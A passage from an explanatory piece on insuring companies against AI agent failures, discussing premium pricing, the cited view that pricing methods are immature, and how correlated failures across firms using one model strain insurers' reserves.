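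Insurance could reach those smaller companies without a separate rule for each kind of work. An insurer might charge less if a deployer keeps separate backups and limits its agent's permissions. But Casper and Mindermann think the methods for pricing agent failures and assigning responsibility are immature. A fair premium is also hard to calculate because the accident rate is unknown.

Common-mode failures make the insurer's problem worse. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Claims will average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will rarely exceed $20 million in any year. If all the companies run the same model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and then owe $1 billion at once. It would need far more money in reserve, or it might refuse to cover shared model faults. Companies would then be uninsured against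 the accidents most likely to hit many of them at the same time.
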